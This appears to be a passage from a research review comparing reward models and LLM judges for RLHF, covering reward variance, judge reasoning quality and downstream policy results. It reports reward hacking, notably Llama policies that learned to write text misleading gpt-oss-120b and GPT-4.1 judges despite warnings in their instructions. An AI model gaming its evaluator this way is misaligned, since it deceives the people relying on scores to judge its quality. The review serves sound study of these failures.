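The Llama result is odd because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from the same raw Llama model and differ only in their later training. A smaller KL penalty didn't close the gap. The Llama-based reward models can't have been bad at ranking Tulu's responses in general, since they were the best of the 17 at best-of-n. The cause is probably something that best-of-n doesn't test, such as the spacing of the scores or the responses that appear only later in training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give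 slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, but the researchers didn't show that this causes the drop.

This result comes from three Llama-based reward models and one policy, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2-7B still trained the third-best Llama policy despite coming from a different developer than Llama, although that experiment used DPO on fixed responses. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

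The way the PPO scores are reported could also explain why they are flat. For each reward model, the researchers report the best checkpoint from several settings, which hides any collapse later in the run. They also average the scores over nine tasks, which can hide a difference on one of them.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for collapse. It compared two LLM judges, the general chat model Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a reasoning model trained for judging. Their accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three tests.

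The researchers used PPO to train a copy of Qwen3-8B against each judge. A response earned +1 if the judge preferred it to a stored response from another model, and −1 if the judge didn't or if the response was much too long. The training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average benchmark score kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

To find out why, Lai and colleagues read the judges' explanations. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and happens to use a bulleted list, while the other is clinical. The judge picks the sympathetic response because of the list, and an accuracy test counts this as a success. The researchers call this spurious correctness. To measure how often it happened among each judge's correct verdicts, they used Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each pair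 of responses and check whether the judge had found the same deciding difference.

| Test | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B wrong reason | RRM-32B wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The policy receives only the judge's verdict, so a bad explanation does no harm by itself. But it suggests that the verdict depends on a feature that only correlated with quality in the test pairs. Once the policy learns to put bulleted lists in unsympathetic replies, lists no longer indicate sympathy, but the judge still rewards them. A fixed set of responses can't reveal this problem, because nobody wrote them to score well with the judge.

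To fix this, Lai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the judge, rewarding a correct verdict only if its explanation also matched the reference, as checked by gpt-oss-120b. The table shows how three versions of the 14-billion-parameter judge performed on HelpSteer3 and the average score of the policy trained against each. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9.

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong reason | Policy's average |
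|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B without further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training the judge on verdicts alone made it more accurate but made its reasons worse. Training it on both verdicts and reasons led to a policy that scored more than 4 points higher on WildBench and Arena-Hard than the policy trained with the verdict-only judge, though both policies scored 31.6 on IFBench.

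Lai and colleagues propose replacing accuracy with a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which a judge gets both the verdict and the reason right. Across seven judges, fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' average scores, depending on the test, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. Much of that contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the paper's tables are 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to policy scores among the six Qwen3 judges, but not for RRM-32B.

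A judge can raise its fidelity partly by learning to explain things as Gemini 3 Pro does, because Gemini wrote the reference explanations for both the tests and the judges' training. A judge's explanation can also differ from the reference and be equally good, since two people can prefer the same response for different reasons.

### Accurate rankings with scores too close together

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor choice for training. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, labeled A to D from best to worst, and two reward models score them on the same scale, from 0 for gibberish to 10 for a perfect response.

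| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Narrow | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.05 |

Two reward models that rank four responses in the same order get the same accuracy on them, even if one model's scores are spread ten times as widely. If the training algorithm only subtracts the group's mean, the wide model's advantages could be 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the narrow model's 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The narrow model's rewards would then contribute a tenth as much to the policy gradient at each step.

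Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy is likely to write. When it is low, the gradient (the direction and size of the update) is small, and they prove that it can't grow quickly during training either. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

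V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the reward model's own scores. In the example, V is 100 times smaller for the narrow model, which raises the minimum time about 4.6-fold.

Two further results have been proved for a simplified policy. First, a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can train it quickly if it scores a really good response much higher than everything else. Second, a reward model that suits one policy may be nearly useless for another, because reward variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write.

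Razin and colleagues put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by 100 without adding any information. They used ArmoRM as the gold evaluator and trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself (Pythia-2.8B, a small open model) and how many from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, and ArmoRM itself.

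| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training against the compressed version of ArmoRM's score raised the original ArmoRM score much more slowly than training against less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training against one of these less accurate models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training against that score directly.

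After one pass, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. Accuracy correlated negatively, at −0.28 on the policy's responses and −0.51 on the dataset's, partly because the comparison includes the artificially compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect reward models, the gold score leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

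High reward variance doesn't help if the rewards are wrong. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but this didn't carry over to the gold score. The best of the four reward models varied by policy.

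The theory also helps explain why Malik and colleagues could predict best-of-n results but not PPO results. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring response regardless of the margin, so the wide and narrow reward models would both choose A.

### Does GRPO solve the problem?

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale, so both reward models in the example produce advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size. Under this interpretation, the slow learning in Razin and colleagues' theorem should largely disappear.

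Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, or a variance of 0.04. The error accounts for less than 1% of the total variance in the wide model's scores (0.04 out of 5.04), but 44% in the narrow model's (0.04 out of 0.09). After GRPO's rescaling, nearly half of the variation in the narrow model's advantages is therefore random.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this. The minimum expected squared error in GRPO's estimate of the update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so with everything else equal, dividing the variance by 100 multiplies the minimum error by 100. Sampling more responses per prompt lowers this minimum but takes more compute.

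In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division raised AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates when rewards came from a scalar reward model, but made little difference when rewards were free of noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also leaves it out, and in its test run the policy improved faster and reached a higher peak without the division.

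But without the division by the standard deviation, low variance again leads to small updates, as in the theorem. A reward model that barely separates the policy's responses will therefore train it either slowly or on noise, depending on whether the developer keeps the division. How bad this is in practice with GRPO remains uncertain, because the experiment with the compressed reward model used RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, but to test whether different policies need different reward models.

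### Where test and training rankings agreed

The best evidence for accuracy tests comes from writing tasks. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a test from writing requests with five requirements each, covering content, style, format and length. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer the full request, then versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed. Responses to versions with more requirements removed should meet the original request less well, so the five responses can be ranked without human labels. A reward model scores well if it puts them in the same order.

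Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three of the reward models they had tested. The resulting policies ranked in the same order on both writing benchmarks as their reward models had on the ranking test.

| Reward model | Agreement with the correct ranking | Place after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' scalar model | 94.6 | 1st |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge | 85.4 | 2nd |
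| Skywork V2, Qwen3 version | 82.5 | 3rd |

The paper calls its test "highly predictive", but that is a strong claim to base on three reward models, since three items fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The winner also had two advantages besides accuracy. Its training pairs were made by removing requirements, the same method that produced the test, and Ren and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as the policy. The second-place judge was also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Only the Skywork model had a different base model, so it would be expected to finish last under Malik and colleagues' mismatch effect, whatever its accuracy.

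*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows developers how to get a more accurate reward model, but not whether it will train a better policy. The study turned 40 chat models with up to 10 billion parameters into reward models, using the same data for each. Half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench at the time were built on Llama 3 models, but in every size group some other model beat Llama by 3 to 14 points. (The largest gap is between a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters and a Llama model half its size.) The paper calls these RewardBench scores "downstream performance", although the study did not train any policies.

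Following Ahrabian and colleagues' scores may even backfire. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were the most reliable replacements for Llama, so a team with a Llama policy that follows the scores will end up with a reward model from another family. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, a much smaller mismatch between policy and reward model lowered the policy's performance by about 4.5 points on average, while higher accuracy among the nine good matched reward models brought no visible gain. Nobody has yet trained policies against a set of reward models like Ahrabian and colleagues' to find out whether the loss from mismatch outweighs any gain from accuracy.

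### When is accuracy informative?

A low RewardBench 2 score predicts a bad policy more reliably than a high score predicts a good one. Malik and colleagues' worst reward models produced clearly worse policies, but among matched reward models scoring above about 50, higher accuracy no longer predicted a better policy. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out reward models, but a lead of a few points at the top of its leaderboard is a weak reason to choose one over another.

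The test also has to cover the task the policy is being trained for. The Llama version of Skywork V2 leads RewardBench 2 with 84.1, nearly 6 points ahead of the Qwen3 version. But on Ren and colleagues' writing test, it came last of six reward models with 75.4, 7 points behind the Qwen3 version. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge responses for individual users, likewise found that its scores correlated with personalized results more closely than general tests' scores did, for both best-of-n and PPO.

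Even within one task, a reward model's test result depends on who wrote the responses. When Ren and colleagues rebuilt their test using responses written by GPT-4o, the Llama version of Skywork V2 rose from 75.4 to 82.8 and overtook another reward model, which stayed at 80.6. The most relevant responses to test on are the policy's own. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on the dataset's responses but not on the policy's tended to produce weak policies and reward hacking. Labeling a few hundred of the policy's responses costs far less than a training run, and the same sample shows how widely the reward model's scores vary.

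Changing how accuracy is calculated may also help. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, though some mistakes barely affect training and a few even help it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* weights mistakes by the harm they are expected to do to the policy. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these weighted measures usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

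All of these measurements describe the policy before training, and they go out of date as it changes. They are most useful for best-of-n and for short runs with a substantial KL penalty, where the policy's responses still resemble the ones in the test. In a long run, the policy can learn to exploit reward model errors that no test pair covered. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B looked the same on three tests, and the rising training reward didn't distinguish them either. Only scoring the policy regularly on separate benchmarks during training revealed the collapse.

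## Do judges that reason before deciding train better models?

Reasoning judges usually beat other LLM judges on static tests, but it is less clear whether they train better policies. Two controlled studies from 2026 trained policies against both kinds of judge and got opposite results. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold evaluator, while policies trained against non-reasoning judges collapsed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that non-reasoning judges trained the better policy in seven of eight settings.

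### Training with a gold evaluator that reasons

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it scores a response, as their gold evaluator. They trained their reasoning judges to imitate that reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning, while they trained their non-reasoning judges to predict only the score. They used each judge to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct with GRPO on about 117,000 general prompts not used to train the judges. The gold evaluator then graded the resulting models on 1,000 other prompts.

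Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum training reward of 9. Gold scores rose at first, then fell steeply, for all three policies and every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. Adding a KL penalty to the Llama run with the 14B judge didn't help either, at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

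Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also came close to the maximum training reward, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to sustain this rise. Its policies' gold scores peaked higher and then fell less than those of policies trained against the 1.7B non-reasoning judge, but they still fell.

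### What the high scores meant

The late surge did not reflect an improvement in quality. Liu and colleagues tested the Llama policy and a second Llama policy, trained against an 8B pairwise reasoning judge, on Arena-Hard v2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table compares both policies with two much larger commercial models. Scores in brackets are without style control.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
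|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 (85.6) | 39.1 (34.4) |
| Llama 8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 (99.2) | 86.2 (97.2) |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4 (89.3) | 86.8 (80.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 (88.8) | 55.9 (70.1) |

The two Llama policies reached these scores by writing text that misled the judges, not by giving better answers. This text misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, even though the judging instructions already included a warning about such attempts. The researchers then rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, without success. Style control offered little protection and even raised the first policy's scores.

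The trick worked less well for the two Qwen policies on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to their different starting models. The Llama policy trained with the pointwise judge also did much worse on hard prompts than on creative writing. The policy trained with the pairwise judge may have done better on hard prompts because it trained on comparisons, which Arena-Hard also uses, or because its judge was twice as large.

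Reward hacking lowers the gold score only if the gold evaluator does not share the errors that the policy exploits in its judge. If it shares them, the score rises and the training looks like a success. The reasoning judges therefore did better by the experiment's standard, even though the final policies were useless as assistants. The gold scores alone can't show whether the slower gains in the first several hundred steps reflected better answers.

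### Reasoning alone was not enough

Liu and colleagues also varied the judges to see which part of their training made the difference. They measured each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 when two raters give identical scores and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
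| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, copied the gold reasoning first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied the gold reasoning first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold evaluator did not predict how well the policies trained with it performed. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only the policies trained with the 4B judge kept improving. Two reasoning judges with almost identical agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, led to opposite results because one had copied the gold evaluator's reasoning and the other had not.

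Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone were rewarded for predicting the right score, regardless of their reasoning. Policies trained with these judges hacked the reward much as policies trained with non-reasoning judges did. An ordinary Qwen3-4B model that reasoned but had no training as a judge did little better. The scores it gave the policies trained with it rose quickly, but their gold scores barely improved.

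Rubrics did not work as a substitute for copied reasoning. The gold evaluator wrote criteria for each prompt, and the 14B non-reasoning judge used them both in its own training and in training the policies. Before the judge was fine-tuned, the rubrics raised its agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, so they contained useful information. After fine-tuning, they added only about 2 points. The resulting judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still collapsed.

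Longer reasoning also helped. When 8B judges learned shorter reasoning from the gold evaluator, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, their agreement fell to 79.9 and 86.0, respectively. The 43-token judge led to the most severe hacking of the three. The 200-token judge trained stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the 982-token judge.

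Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. Their results also fit a less encouraging explanation, that a judge that copies an evaluator's reasoning also copies its weaknesses. The more closely the judge copies the evaluator, the more likely a trick that works on one will work on the other. Human ratings of the policies' responses could distinguish between these explanations, but the study doesn't include any.

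### Training with a gold evaluator that gives only a verdict

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing. For their gold evaluator, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 story pairs from LitBench, a collection drawn from Reddit in which the story with more votes counts as the better one. They trained it to pick the better story without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

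This gold evaluator then labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, which the researchers used to train Qwen3 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned the verdicts through ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with one point for a correct verdict and none for a wrong one. (The code also added a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders. But the bonus doubled every correct reward in a group, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation canceled it.)

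The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. For the 4B model, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B brought accuracy to only 64.7%, so the researchers chose GRPO.

They then trained Qwen3 policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared each pair in both orders. Pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out did not count. Training ran for about 460 steps, and every ten steps the policy also wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold evaluator compared these stories to give each snapshot of the policy an Elo rating.

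The table shows how far the best snapshot from the non-reasoning judge's run led the best one from the reasoning judge's run. The last column converts each gap into the share of comparisons the non-reasoning judge's policy should win.

| Policy | Judge | Elo gap | 95% interval | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
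| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The average gap is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. To depend less on one lucky peak, we can average the five best snapshots from each run, which gives a gap of 107 points and the same seven wins out of eight. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. However, all the intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, and they don't account for random variation between training runs because each combination had only one run.

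Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In a separately rated set of runs with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972. This is the overoptimization pattern Gao and colleagues described.

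Those runs also suggest that the way the judges learned to reason was part of the problem. Before any training as a judge, the 4B model trained a better policy when it reasoned, with a peak rating of 542 compared with 476 when it didn't. After judge training, the order reversed. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge peaked at 961, compared with 803 for the reasoning judge, even though the non-reasoning judge had lower static accuracy.

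### More accurate checkpoints and larger judges

The researchers also saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. This result gives developers a reason to test earlier checkpoints as well as the most accurate one. It doesn't establish that judge training should stop early, because the experiment was shorter (40,000 prompts instead of about 90,000) and compared single runs.

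Making the judge larger improved the policy more reliably, at least when the judge didn't reason. For a 4B policy, the average gold rating of the five best snapshots rose from 1467 with a 4B non-reasoning judge to 1513 with an 8B one and 1630 with a 14B one. The last rating nearly matched the 1645 of an 8B policy trained against a 4B judge. Larger reasoning judges helped less steadily, and the policy trained against the 8B one rated slightly higher than the policy trained against the 14B one, at 1488 compared with 1437.

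In a simple fit to all 16 combinations, the estimated gain from doubling the judge's size is about 136 Elo points without reasoning and 116 with it. Because the fit has six coefficients and is based on only 16 results, it is a rough summary and can't support predictions for larger models.

Larger policies also benefited from training, but with a 4B reasoning judge they declined sooner. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4B policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8B policy at around step 130. This may be because more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses faster. However, Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they measured progress by KL divergence, so the larger policies may instead have moved away from their starting points in fewer steps.

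### A second judge saw little difference

Raychev and colleagues checked the main result with a different model, Qwen3-235B. For each judge size, 4B and 14B, they took two 4B policies, one trained with a reasoning judge and the other with a non-reasoning judge, and used the snapshot of each that the gold evaluator rated highest. Qwen3-235B then compared the two policies' stories on 40 prompts. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges were 4B and 25 of 40 when they were 14B. Together that is 42 of 80, or 52.5% (95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%), so the check doesn't show which kind of judge is better.

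The Qwen3-235B comparison is more informative about the size of the difference. If Qwen3-235B shared the gold evaluator's preferences, the Elo gaps of 135 and 269 would imply about 60 wins out of 80, and even the lower ends of their intervals would imply about 50. A large part of the advantage therefore seems to depend on which model does the grading.

Another reason for caution is that the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge wrote repetitive stories. In the runs with a 4B policy and 4B judges, 94% of the stories from its best snapshot opened with the same line. Its stories also repeated lines more often than those from the policy trained with the reasoning judge. The gold evaluator compares two stories at a time, so it cannot penalize a policy for opening nearly every story the same way.

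### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in more than whether the judges reason:

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, without reasoning |
| Training of the reasoning judges | Copied the gold reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
| Prompts | General | Creative writing |
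| Policy training | GRPO, mostly with pointwise scores | Online DPO, with pairwise verdicts |
| Length of training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Better judges, according to the gold evaluator | Reasoning | Non-reasoning, in seven of eight settings |

In each study, the winning judges were those built most like the gold evaluator. The evaluator that reasoned favored policies trained by judges that had copied its reasoning, while the evaluator that gave only verdicts favored policies trained by judges that did the same. Raychev and colleagues suggest that this similarity may explain their own result. Their gold evaluator and non-reasoning judges come from the same model family and were trained in the same way, so they may have the same biases on unfamiliar stories. The weak result from Qwen3-235B fits this explanation, although that model is also a Qwen3 that judged without reasoning.

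The studies agree on reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that these judges led to reward hacking, and all of Raychev and colleagues' trained reasoning judges were of this type. The studies therefore disagree about judges that also copied a strong evaluator's reasoning. The creative-writing study could not test such judges because its gold evaluator produced no reasoning to copy. Its 4B judge that imitated Qwen3-32B is not a real substitute for one, because the Qwen3-32B model it imitated had not learned to predict the votes.

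The remaining conflict is over non-reasoning judges, which led to severe hacking in one study and fairly stable gains in the other. The use of pairwise verdicts can't explain this by itself, because a pairwise non-reasoning judge also led to severe hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The training algorithm might explain it, since GRPO pushed the policies much further than DPO did in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, though their DPO used fixed responses.

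The creative-writing policies may also not have reached the worst overoptimization. In a separate test with a non-reasoning judge, lowering DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.002, which lets the policy move further from its starting model, raised the peak gold rating by more than 700 points. A policy that had already learned everything useful from the judge would probably get worse if allowed to move further.

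Judges that decide without reasoning first could work better for creative writing if readers' preferences are hard to put into words. The static results count against this, because the reasoning judges predicted the gold evaluator's choices better. To separate all these explanations, researchers would need to train both kinds of judge under both kinds of gold evaluator, with the same prompts and algorithm, and have people rate the resulting responses.

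### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

If reasoning fails when training rewards only the verdict, one possible remedy is to reward the reasons too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons in which annotators explained their choices. R-Align (Lai and colleagues) used explanations written by Gemini for a similar purpose.

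Wang and colleagues give another example of a judge reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Human annotators prefer one set of advertisements partly because the other exceeds a 100-character limit, and OpenAI's o3 gives the same reason. The smaller o3-mini picks the same set, but because that set has emoji and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters".

To train a better judge, a language model first splits the annotators' explanations into separate reasons. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. Another model matches the two lists, pairing each of the judge's reasons with at most one human reason. The judge's reward is

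R = C · (1/n) · Σ P(k)

where C is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of human reasons. The sum covers the positions k at which the judge gave a matching reason, and P(k) is the share of its first k reasons that match.

Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match theirs. If its verdict is correct, the judge earns (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. Moving the unmatched reason to the end raises the reward to 0.5, so the judge learns to put the important reasons first. Both parts of the reward are necessary, because when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

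The comparison judge received a reward for correct verdicts alone, and its reasons got worse during training. Wang and colleagues measured the share of human reasons that each judge recovered, on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons:

| Judge (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on verdicts | 21.1% | 16.8% |
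| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The judge trained on verdicts also compared the two responses less often. The share of its reasons that praised one response without mentioning the other grew from 18% to 62%. When the judge was rewarded for its reasons, that share fell below 1%. The drop in comparisons could plausibly explain the poor results of reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, though neither of the other studies measured the quality of its judges' reasons.

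Wang and colleagues then used both judges to train a policy with GRPO for 90 steps and tested it on Arena-Hard v2.0:

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Judge trained on verdicts | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

Only the 7-point gain on creative writing is well outside the benchmark's margin of error; the gain on hard prompts is 2 points. Part of this difference arises because scores are compressed near the bottom of the scale, but the creative-writing gain is still more than twice as large in log-odds. The researchers suggest that creative-writing prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit or a plot element, that a careless judge fails to check.

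### Extending human reasons to more data

Written explanations are expensive, and most preference data has none. *EnGRICH* (2026) starts with 12,000 comparisons that come with human explanations and extends what they teach to another 48,000 that have only a verdict. A rubric generator learns from the explanations to list up to five points that a good critique of two particular responses should cover. A second model then marks how the judge's critique handles each point. With m points covered correctly, u missing and e stated wrongly, the quality of the critique is

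q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

so a false claim costs more than an omission. A critique that covers two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. The judge earns nothing for a wrong verdict and 1 + λq for a correct one, where λ sets the weight of the critique. A correct verdict with worthless reasons therefore still earns a full point, whereas Wang and colleagues' formula would give it zero.

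The method also helps with pairs that the judge gets wrong on every attempt, which would otherwise provide no training signal for GRPO. The judge receives feedback on the points one of its critiques missed or misstated, but not the correct verdict, and tries again. If the new verdict is correct, the new attempt replaces the old one in the group.

The researchers used this method and three others to train judges from Gemma 3 12B. They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-4B-Instruct policy for 100 GRPO steps. GPT-5.5 judged the policies' responses on Arena-Hard.

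| Judge's training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Similarity to human critiques | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| *EnGRICH* | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

*EnGRICH* produced the best policy on all three benchmarks and the only one whose IFEval score rose, but each lead is small. On IFEval, its policy is ahead of the verdict-only judge's by 3.3 points (18 of 541 prompts), short of the roughly 4 points needed for a clear difference at this level. Its 2.2-point lead on 250 creative-writing prompts is also within the margin of error. The consistent direction is encouraging, but repeated training runs are needed to confirm it.

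Wang and colleagues' method shows no advantage here over training on verdicts alone, though it had a 7-point advantage in their own experiment. The comparison is uneven because their method needs a human explanation for every pair. It could use only the 12,000 explained comparisons, while the verdict-only judge trained on all 60,000.

The judges in both studies gave better reasons but also became more accurate, so either change could have improved the policies. *EnGRICH*'s Gemma judge averaged 70.3 on seven static tests, against 67.4 for the verdict-only judge. Wang and colleagues' judge scored 82.0 on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, against 75.7 for their verdict-only judge. Neither study isolated the effect of the reasons by training policies against two equally accurate judges that gave different reasons.

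Neither study trained a policy with a non-reasoning judge, so their results can inform how to train a reasoning judge but don't show whether to use one. Their runs also lasted only 90 or 100 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the misleading strategy succeeded only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so the shorter runs may have ended long before a policy could find a similar one.

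## Which rewards improve instruction following?

Training against a preference reward model often makes a policy better at chat but worse at following explicit instructions. A reward model that has learned what people like can score a warm, well-organized email above a plainer one that stays within the word limit. Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama policy lost nearly 14 points on IFEval when trained against such a model. In the Nemotron-Cascade project, Wang and colleagues saw a larger drop with a much larger, 72-billion-parameter reward model. RLHF raised their 8-billion-parameter reasoning policy from 71.7 to 89.9 on Arena-Hard but cut its IFEval score from 66.3 to 45.5. They suspect that the reward model gives higher scores to qualities that conflict with strict constraints. The policy also learned these preferences on many prompts that resembled IFEval's.

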